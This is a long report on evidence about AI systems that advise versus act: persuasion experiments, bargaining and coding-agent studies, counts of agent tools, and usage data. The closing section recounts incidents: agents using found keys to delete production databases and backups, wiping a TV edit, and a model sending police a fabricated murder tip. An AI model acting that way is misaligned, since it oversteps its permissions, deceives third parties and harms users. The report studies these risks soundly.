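Acting on advice also takes effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults in total, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The models dated from 2025 and 2026 and included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other, compared with discussing a neutral topic.

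Signing a petition required only a name, an email address and a few clicks. The same conversations raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions by an average of eight pence. The two effects aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that advice works best when acting on it takes little effort. They also show that a model can change people's behaviour when instructed to, whereas GPT-5.5 in the lottery experiment had no instruction to raise or lower donations.

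### Persuasion in ordinary use

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues found, however, that the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Filling a conversation with information was among the best ways to change minds, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

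These experiments also paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best recent test of persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 people used it for their own purposes. For some of them, the researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This is a simpler case than a model that steers its users to serve its own goals.

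After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). One openly persuasive conversation with a separate group moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. The open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by one point, which was too little to distinguish from no effect.

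The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But the lack of opportunities explains only part of the weak result. Among people the arguments did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those with more openings for the subject didn't change their minds more. Brief mentions probably persuade less than full arguments, and the passages about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

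People who received the hidden version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, which is a drawback for anyone who might want to use that version. A determined company could argue harder, or train the model to be more persuasive, at a greater risk of discovery. However, Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because views on it should be easy to change, so they would expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue.

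### Small effects on many people

An adviser with modest influence can still change a great deal if enough people consult it. OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to Chen and colleagues. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in a thousand of them asks about the same symptom and that a faulty answer changes what 5% of those people do. The answer would then affect 11,500 people a week, more than any individual doctor with the same mistaken belief could.

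Advice from copies of the same model tends to lean the same way, just as agents that share a model tend to err in the same direction. If a million people asked their friends about pensions, the friends' opinions would partly cancel out, but a tendency shared by every copy of a model would not.

The pension experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o came from the same company and received identical information, but recommended quite different levels of risk. If a company replaced one with the other, and its users responded as the participants did, their average portfolio would move more than a third of the way from the first recommendation to the second, without anyone having set out to persuade them. The shift could well be smaller in practice, because people describe their circumstances differently and real answers would therefore vary more than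 the experiment's two fixed portfolios did.

The hospital experiment shows such a shift in practice, from prescriptions towards tests, although most of the patients never used the chatbot. Chen and colleagues attribute the direction of the shift to developers' fear of legal liability, since recommending a drug is riskier for the company than recommending a test. It is unclear whether patients benefited. Unnecessary prescriptions are a known problem, but some of the prescriptions no longer written may have been appropriate, and some of the extra tests may have been useless.

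However, doctors treated their patients who did not have the chatbot as before, and the differences in their practice disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. Among patients who had received access, testing remained 1.6 points higher in the following months, but the drop in prescriptions faded.

How much an advice-only system can change also depends on what people ask it. A shift of one percentage point could decide a close election, but only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. People bring up their health far more often, usually because they are about to decide what to do.

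## What happens when the same model advises in one case and acts in another?

Trials of advice measure how closely people follow a recommendation, but not what would have happened if the system had acted instead. Measuring that requires an experiment that gives some people an adviser and others an agent, ideally both built on the same model. Only a few such experiments exist. The most direct one used a bargaining game, and most of the others involved programming.

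### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with chips of several colours. The chips are worth different amounts to different players, and players know only their own values. Two players can therefore both gain from a swap if each gives up chips that the other values more. On each turn, one player proposes a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one is picked at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine turns, and players earn a bonus based on how much value they gained.

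Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game it was an adviser, which recommended a move and explained why, and the player could submit the recommendation, change it or ignore it. In another it was a coach, which commented on moves the player had drafted. In the third it was a delegate, which chose a move and made it. The player could read the delegate's reasons but couldn't stop the move. All three members of a group had the same kind of help available in each game, and each decided turn by turn whether to use it. Nobody could see whether the others were using it.

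Zhu and colleagues scored each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible with its chips. Groups without AI, from an earlier experiment, averaged 53.7%. Access to the delegate raised the score by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). The experiment therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the delegate helped.

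About a third of the players never let the delegate make a proposal, which would have lowered its average effect. Adjusting for this raises the estimated gain per player from 2.8 points to 4.3. The larger figure is also uncertain, and it includes whatever players gained from other people's use of the delegate.

When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Many who chose the adviser said they liked to stay in control. Players were not told in the instructions that the model bargained better than people do, so they may also have seen little reason to trust it with a move they couldn't stop.

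### What the human filter explains

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. Players used the adviser for only 55% of their proposals. When they did, they changed its recommended offer about 29% of the time, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of its users changed an offer after reading its comments, and players kept their original decision to accept or decline a trade 96% of the time.

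These changes reduced the gains from trade, because the model's offers tended to be better. People proposed trades of about 10 chips on their own, compared with 12 or 13 with the model. People in the earlier experiment had also favoured even swaps, such as one chip for one, which look fair but often don't achieve all the possible gains. In games with the adviser, accepted offers made with its help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for offers that players wrote alone.

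But the filter seems to explain only a small part of the difference between the delegate and the adviser. Offers made with the adviser's help led to 158 trades with an average gain of 3.20, and the delegate's offers led to 160 trades with an average gain of 3.29. The larger difference was in the offers people wrote without help, which led to 186 trades with an average gain of 3.11 in delegate games, but only 157 with an average gain of 2.68 in adviser games. Multiplying the number of trades by the average gain shows that these unaided offers produced about 88% of the delegate games' lead in total gain.

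One possible explanation is that the delegate's offers improved the game for everyone. Players who had access to the delegate but never used it for a proposal gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier games without AI, and slightly more than players who used it.

However, players chose whether to use the delegate, and good bargainers may have preferred to play by hand. Zhu and colleagues think this explains at least part of the 21.6%, because the adviser contributed about as many good offers to its games as the delegate did, yet people who didn't use the adviser gained nothing. The 21.6% figure was also not quite statistically significant, even before correction (p = 0.054).

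Several features of the experiment favoured the delegate. The model took about 10.5 seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider the adviser's recommendation or the coach's comments. The researchers had built an agent that beat people at the game. When it played all three seats in a simulation, it reached 59.5% of the possible gain, so people who overrode it would usually have made things worse. The groups that had no AI came from a different experiment, so the comparison with them is weaker than the comparison among the three kinds of help.

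The game also ended within an hour, so nobody had to live with a reputation for hard bargaining. Colleagues who will trade favours for years might sensibly choose an even swap that wastes some value. Players also thought they were dealing with people, so they might have been more suspicious of the same offers if they had known a model made them.

### Judging an action and taking it

When a model acts instead of advising, no person filters its decisions before they are carried out, and the decisions themselves may also change. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which the right response could be to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out the task with tools than when judging whether a proposed action should go ahead.

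In the card dispute, for example, a model might say that an agent should check with the customer before alleging fraud, then allege fraud without checking once it has her login. The models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so a general inability to follow rules doesn't explain the gap between judging and acting. But asking the same question in a different but equivalent way also changed how often a model acted, by up to 52.5 percentage points, so some of the gap may come from how the test presented the task.

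### Programmers with a copilot and with an agent

Programmers commonly use two kinds of AI tool. A copilot suggests code, which the programmer inserts and runs. A coding agent edits the files and runs the code itself.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 study in which 20 students used GitHub Copilot, which advised them, and OpenHands, a coding agent, for 40 minutes each. All of the students used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent before. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and students using Copilot could choose that model or others of similar ability. The tasks included fixing bugs in large existing programs and collecting data from the web. The researchers chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

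Participants completed 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent. Including the agent's working time, the total was 27.9 minutes, so the agent saved effort but didn't finish sooner. These averages come from very few people, since 25% of 20 participants is five.

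Both tools wrote most of the code, so much of the difference came from getting it to run. With Copilot, participants had to install the right software, run the program themselves and pass any error messages back to the chat. One participant spent about eight minutes on the installation alone. The agent installed the software and ran the program itself, so it could try to fix errors without waiting for anyone.

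Participants weren't clearly more satisfied with the agent, and they tended to say they would rather continue with Copilot. When asked whose output they understood better, 55% said Copilot's. Apart from its size, the study's main weakness is that it compared two different products, so it can't separate the effect of being able to act from the effects of their other differences.

### Better programs, less understanding

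In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. Both tools used the same model, GPT-4.1. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements.

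The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look through it. The questions covered which functions the code contained and what would happen if a particular part changed. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers conventionally call a large difference.

In a final task, everyone had to add features to their program with help only from the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but its students had started with better programs because they had used the agent. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse at adding features.

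Reviewing the agent's work more closely may help somewhat. Students who accepted its changes one file at a time answered about 78% of the questions correctly, compared with about 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. But these groups had only seven and six students, and the closer reviewers already knew more about web programming. The closer reviewers still scored below the chatbot group's average.

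Users of the agent recognised that they understood less but still preferred it to a chatbot. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." In the bargaining game, people preferred the adviser, perhaps because proposing a trade takes much less effort than writing a program.

The study's main weakness is its chatbot, which couldn't see the students' code and could write no more than five lines at a time. An ordinary chatbot can write a whole program for the user to paste in, and might harm understanding almost as much as the agent did. The study therefore shows what students lose when they stop writing code, but not how much of that loss comes from the agent's ability to edit files.

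### Agents in open-source projects

Laboratory tasks also end before anyone has to maintain the code. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) covers open-source projects from January 2024 to November 2025, as they began to receive work from agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. In 401 of the projects, the agent was the first AI tool to leave a visible trace. Another 117 had already used editors with built-in AI. The researchers compared both groups with similar projects that hadn't adopted agents.

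In projects where the agent came first, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 36% and lines added rose by 77%. In projects that already used AI editors, commits rose by 3% and lines added fell by 6%, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The AI editors may have already delivered much of the benefit an agent could offer. But the projects with AI editors were also busier and more popular, so reviewing and coordinating changes may have limited how much an agent could speed them up.

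Code quality appeared to fall in both groups. A measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%, and warnings from automatic checks rose by about 18%, although the increase in warnings was not statistically significant in the smaller group.

The study's main weakness is that the projects chose whether and when to adopt agents. In the group with AI editors, complexity was already higher than expected two months before the first agent contribution, so the agents can't have caused all of the increase. The study also covers many different agents, so it doesn't hold the model constant.

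### When the person knows better

The human filter should help when the person is better at the task than the model, as the doctors in the sepsis study were.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents that act in professional software. In one part, a human expert watched the agent work, took over when it made a serious mistake, and then handed back control. Working alone, the best agent completed 24.4% of the multi-step tasks in a single program, and the researchers concluded that collaboration with a person had substantial practical value. Agents rarely asked for help when they were unsure, so an expert couldn't rely on them to point out their own mistakes. The experts also did some of the work themselves, so the benefit didn't come only from spotting errors.

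Some mistakes are hard to see in the finished work. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research system that studied the same question about statistical methods twice. When it ran alone, it wrote a paper that looked complete, but its experiment had produced identical results for every method it was supposed to compare. When a person guided the design of the experiment, the results differed between methods. This is a single example. The researchers also found that badly timed guidance helped less.

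Records of everyday programming also suggest that people remove errors. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of programmers working with coding agents. Of the code that the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in commits, and users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. When agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code they wrote with an agent.

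Human checking may not explain all of the difference in vulnerabilities. Programmers who leave everything to an agent may be less experienced or working on projects where security matters less. All of the programmers had also volunteered to share their sessions.

Handing over a whole task can also take more time than it saves. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that people who used AI to help with their work were 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who used it to automate the work were 17.7% slower. Those who automated spent more of their time reviewing and debugging. An agent from late 2026 would probably need less correction than the tools available in 2025.

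*AutoAnalysis* (2026), which combines the results of many experiments, found that the strongest predictor of whether AI helped people was whether the AI or the person performed better alone. People with AI did much better than people without it when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was.

An agent also has to be able to use the help it gets. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compared models working alone with the same models when a participant in the human role could supply information, feedback or permission. On average, adding this participant raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points, and the safety rate on one type of task by 26.9 points. Models that could understand the input and act on it benefited most.

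### From code written to software released

Agents can produce far more work without a similar increase in finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers from a year earlier.

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work under a programmer's supervision brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that complete whole tasks on their own brought it to 180%.

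The increase was much smaller for finished software. For programmers who adopted all three generations of tools, output changed as follows:

| Output | Compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

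The benefit of moving from suggestions to agents also shrinks between commits and releases. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and all three generations together raised them by 30%. Agents therefore added about 140 percentage points to the increase in commits but only about 20 to the increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while the effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by:

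[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in what it receives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. A value below 1 means the two mostly complement each other, and Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25.

Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.5. Doubling the amount of code would then raise the output of the next stage by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because people could still review only so much. In practice, programmers can use some of the time they save to review code, so the limit is less strict than this calculation suggests.

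Releasing more apps also doesn't necessarily lead to more use. The researchers examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found a moderate increase in new apps overall. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be worse, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the researchers can't tell which from the data.

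The programmers in this study also chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a large project. However, their activity before adoption followed the same trend as the comparison group's, and the effects the researchers found for autocomplete were similar to those in earlier randomised experiments. The study provides little evidence about software that companies build for their own use, or about code quality.

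Better agents could relax the limit by writing code that needs less review, or by taking over more of the reviewing. In the second case, more of their work would reach users without a person checking it.

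## How much power to act have AI systems been given, and who can see it?

Researchers can't easily measure how much of agents' work already takes effect unchecked, because people who connect tools to a model rarely have to tell anyone. A customer who gives an agent her bank login doesn't report it, and neither do most companies. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. The two largest studies counted the tools that developers publish and the tool calls that one company's models make.

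### Counting the tools

Stein searched for tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting tools to models. A search of GitHub and Smithery, an online directory of MCP servers, found 73,338 possible servers. Removing duplicates, entries nobody had marked as a favourite, and pages that weren't servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then classified each tool as reading, analysing or acting, based on the tool's description. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning classified samples for comparison and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

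The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, action tools' share rose from 21% to 71%.

General-purpose tools, especially those that operate a browser or a whole computer, accounted for most of this increase. Their share of all downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. Tools that only read were mostly limited to one service. Many agents that can act therefore also have few limits on where they act. However, people agreed less often (72%) with the model's classification of which tools were general-purpose.

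Some action tools edit files, while others send cryptocurrency. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. To estimate the stakes, Stein used a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was an exception, with more action tools than expected for a high-stakes field. In other high-stakes occupations, tools usually handled the less risky parts of the job. For example, medical tools could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

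AI systems also help to write many of these tools. Coding agents often leave a label in a project's history, and Stein found such traces in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. If agents can write tools for other agents, what agents can do no longer depends on how much time programmers have. But the figure includes tools that programmers requested, such as a calendar tool written with Claude Code, so it doesn't show that agents are deciding to extend their own powers.

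The true share is probably higher. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified the documentation of 85 as AI-written, and Stein's method flagged only 24 of those. Some of the increase may come from programmers who used to copy code from a chatbot, which leaves no trace, and now use agents, which leave one.

### Why a download is not a use

A download shows only that a computer fetched a server's code, not that an agent called one of its tools. A company that sets up a new machine for every test might download the same server hundreds of times a day. Someone who switches on a ready-made calendar connection in the Claude app downloads nothing, even if an agent uses it every morning. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and suggests that these may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

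The 65% figure also depends on how developers bundle tools. Most servers offer several, and Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a server has four tools that read and 16 that act, and 1,000 people download it only to read their files. This method would count 16,000 uses of action tools, although nobody had used one.

On NPM, one of the two download sites in the study, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so a few popular servers can shift the whole result. Only 36% of the published tools could act, so action tools make up a high share of downloads because particular servers are popular. The study provides good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but much weaker evidence about how often agents use them.

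### What one company's models do

Anthropic can see which tools its models call. It had Claude score a sample of almost a million calls for risk and autonomy, and look for signs of human control. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It also judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and that only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible.

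The 0.8% is much lower than the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi placed in the class whose effects are hardest to undo. The two studies used different definitions and measured different things. An agent with an email tool may read a hundred files for every message it sends.

Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect a large share of tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action about 55% of the time (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, these actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many long programming tasks would include none. Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, so an agent that edits files 200 times counts far more in the sample than one that sends a single message to a customer.

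People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as involving a person, but only 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users, who allow agents more freedom, may also give them harder tasks.

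Anthropic could study whole sessions only in its own programming agent, Claude Code. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted runs lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and many of the new users did different kinds of work.

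People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who distrust the tool may stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

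### How far to trust these figures

Claude made all the judgements about safeguards, human involvement and irreversibility, and for privacy reasons Anthropic couldn't check most of them by hand. In the cases Anthropic could check, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved. But Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was, for example when an agent was moderating a message that somebody had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits.

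Other errors could make the figures too low. A customer might have an employee review an agent's work in a separate system that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest calls also seemed to come from security tests, so they may not have affected anything real.

The study also covers only one company's models, and customers of other companies may use agents differently. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, far less than the 90% of downloads that went to software and IT tools in Stein's data. The categories aren't identical, but the difference suggests that download figures overstate how much agents are confined to programming. Stein also found that the download figures are skewed slightly towards developers, since IT tools made up only about 80% of the uses recorded on Smithery.

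### Later figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A user's message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per message for users who seemed expert in the task, and about five for novices.

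The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring or running software rose from 14% to 21%. The latter work is more likely to affect systems that other people are using. The study excludes sessions that ran without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% said they let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may come from differences in who answered. The figures also combine companies that already allow such changes with companies that only plan to.

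### Who can see what

Suppose the customer's agent files her card dispute through a tool that her bank provides. The model's developer can see the call, including the transaction number and the reason, but not whether the bank accepts the claim or cancels her card. Similarly, Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place. It also can't reliably tell which of a customer's calls belong to the same task. If a company runs a freely available model on its own computers, the model's developer sees nothing.

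A company that builds an agent can record everything the agent does, but it may not know about every agent on its computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes software for finding agents that employees install without approval. A tool server on an employee's computer runs with that employee's permissions. One agent may start several other programs as it works, so a detector has to recognise groups of related programs. It can also look for configuration files, which show that somebody has installed an agent even when it isn't running.

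An organisation such as a bank may see only a completed form, and be unable to tell whether a customer or her agent filled it in. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots. Of the agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate, 97.7% carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem and classified the sessions itself, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

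Outside researchers depend on the traces that agents leave in public. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for the labels and configuration files that coding agents leave on GitHub. They estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects had used a coding agent by February 2026. Programmers can switch many of these traces off. Most other work leaves no public record, so nobody could do the same study of, for example, agents that handle insurance claims.

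Regulators usually see even less, because they depend on what companies publish or report. The Bank of England's *The BoE's approach to innovation in AI, DLT, quantum computing* describes monitoring the adoption of new technologies as part of the Bank's role. A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations focused on herding, where many traders make the same move at once. Simulations can show how agents might affect a market, but the Bank would need other data to count the agents already trading in it.

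### Watching payment tools

The UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England have tried to fill part of this gap by monitoring public tools. For example, Stein tracked MCP servers that let agents make payments. A language model classified the servers by how much they could do, from showing past payments, to creating a payment request, to sending money through a company such as PayPal or directly from a cryptocurrency wallet. People who checked a sample agreed with its classifications 83% of the time.

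The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about a 34-fold increase. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown roughly in line with everything else. The kind of payment may matter more than the number of servers. Stein found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency, which has less regulatory oversight and fewer ways to reverse a mistake. A customer can dispute a duplicate charge on her card, but she often has nobody to ask for help if an agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong person.

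Stein compared this method with other ways for a government to learn about agents:

| Source | When it detects a new use | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools | Often before wide use | Cheap and easy to automate | Misses private tools and doesn't show who uses the public ones |
| News, job adverts and company websites | Early | Can link a use to a particular company | Often lacks detail |
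| Surveys and interviews | Months or a year later | Can cover private and high-stakes uses | Slow and expensive |
| Model companies' data | Once people use it | Wide coverage of real use | Needs the companies' agreement and may miss the highest-stakes uses |

Public tools can give regulators several months' warning of what companies will release officially. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions in April and August 2025. A tool that lets agents use a wallet from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version. But these tools caught on, and most of the 177,436 tools probably won't, so a regulator that reacted to every new one would raise many false alarms.

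Payment systems could also record agents' actions directly. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, discusses requiring people to register wallets that agents control and flagging unusual payments that agents start. These measures would show actual payments rather than tools that might make them. They would work less well for an agent that logs in to a bank's website as the customer, because its payments would look like the customer's own.

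Such records would matter more if people stopped approving each payment. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Developers and governments usually test a model before its release. A test might show that a model wrongly alleges fraud in 1% of card disputes, but not how many people will later give the model access to their bank accounts. That number affects how many of the false claims reach a bank unchecked.

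What a model can do in practice may also change without a new model. The longest runs in Claude Code nearly doubled in length in about three months, and Anthropic found that the rise was steady, with no jumps when it released new models. So the increase probably came partly from users trusting the agent more or giving it bigger tasks, and from improvements to the surrounding software. A test before release would have missed this change.

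Counting tools can't replace testing, because it doesn't show how often a model makes mistakes. It also becomes less informative as agents switch to general-purpose tools. A tool named "send_payment" is easy to find in a public directory, but an agent with a browser can make the same payment on a shop's website, and the count would include only the browser. Stein suggests also tracking published "skills", which are written instructions for using tools to do a particular job, such as filing a tax return. Even that would fail if agents began to write their own tools as needed, since those tools might never appear in a directory.

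## What has happened when AI systems acted on live systems and institutions?

Most of the evidence on what happens when an AI agent uses a tool badly comes from incidents that companies disclose or journalists report. Nobody knows how many go unreported, so these incidents are better evidence of how agents cause harm than of how often they do.

### Deleted databases

In April 2026, a programming agent at the startup PocketOS deleted the company's live production database in nine seconds. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was a Cursor product running on Claude Opus, and it found an access key in the company's code while working on a routine task. It used the key to delete the database and then the backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, adds that the agent apologised afterwards. Both are short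 press accounts, so the exact sequence of events is less certain than the loss of the data.

The agent could do this because it was able to run commands and had found a key to the database. Neither account suggests that anyone had given it the key for this purpose. An agent can therefore use any credentials it finds, not only those its users chose to give it.

An advice-only assistant might have made the same mistake and recommended deleting the database. But a programmer would then have had to find the key, connect to the database and run the command, which would have given her several chances to notice that the database was live. She might still have deleted it, since programmers deleted live databases by accident long before AI.

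A missing production database is hard to overlook, so someone probably noticed quickly. Noticing quickly didn't help much, because nobody can read what an agent is doing and stop it within nine seconds.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a similar case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent reported its own mistake, but backups saved only part of the data. An AI adviser with the same false belief would have told the developer that the database was safe to wipe, and the developer may well have known that it wasn't.

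Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that in October an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season, and that the backups also failed.

Backups failed at least partly in all three cases, but this doesn't mean that they usually fail, because a company that restores its data within an hour is less likely to make the news. The PocketOS case shows that a backup offers little protection if the agent can access a key that lets it delete the backup.

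### A false tip about a murder

The deleted data belonged to the agents' users, but agents can also affect organisations that have never dealt with them. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes an automated test by Anthropic in which the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages, on a police website about unsolved murders, described a real case and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named the street mentioned on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

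None of this was true, and the page didn't even describe a perpetrator, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) notes. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), so the police couldn't have replied.

Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. But the company acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The list covers many of the ways a web agent could cause trouble, but sending an anonymous tip doesn't require a login, an account, personal data or a purchase. A false tip can still be destructive, because detectives may spend days on it or question an innocent person. The model would have had to work that out from what police do with tips.

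If Anthropic had set a stricter rule and banned all form submissions, the model couldn't have used most search boxes, which are also forms. Rules about types of action tend to leave gaps or block harmless actions. The alternative is to write rules about consequences, but these depend on the model's judgement.

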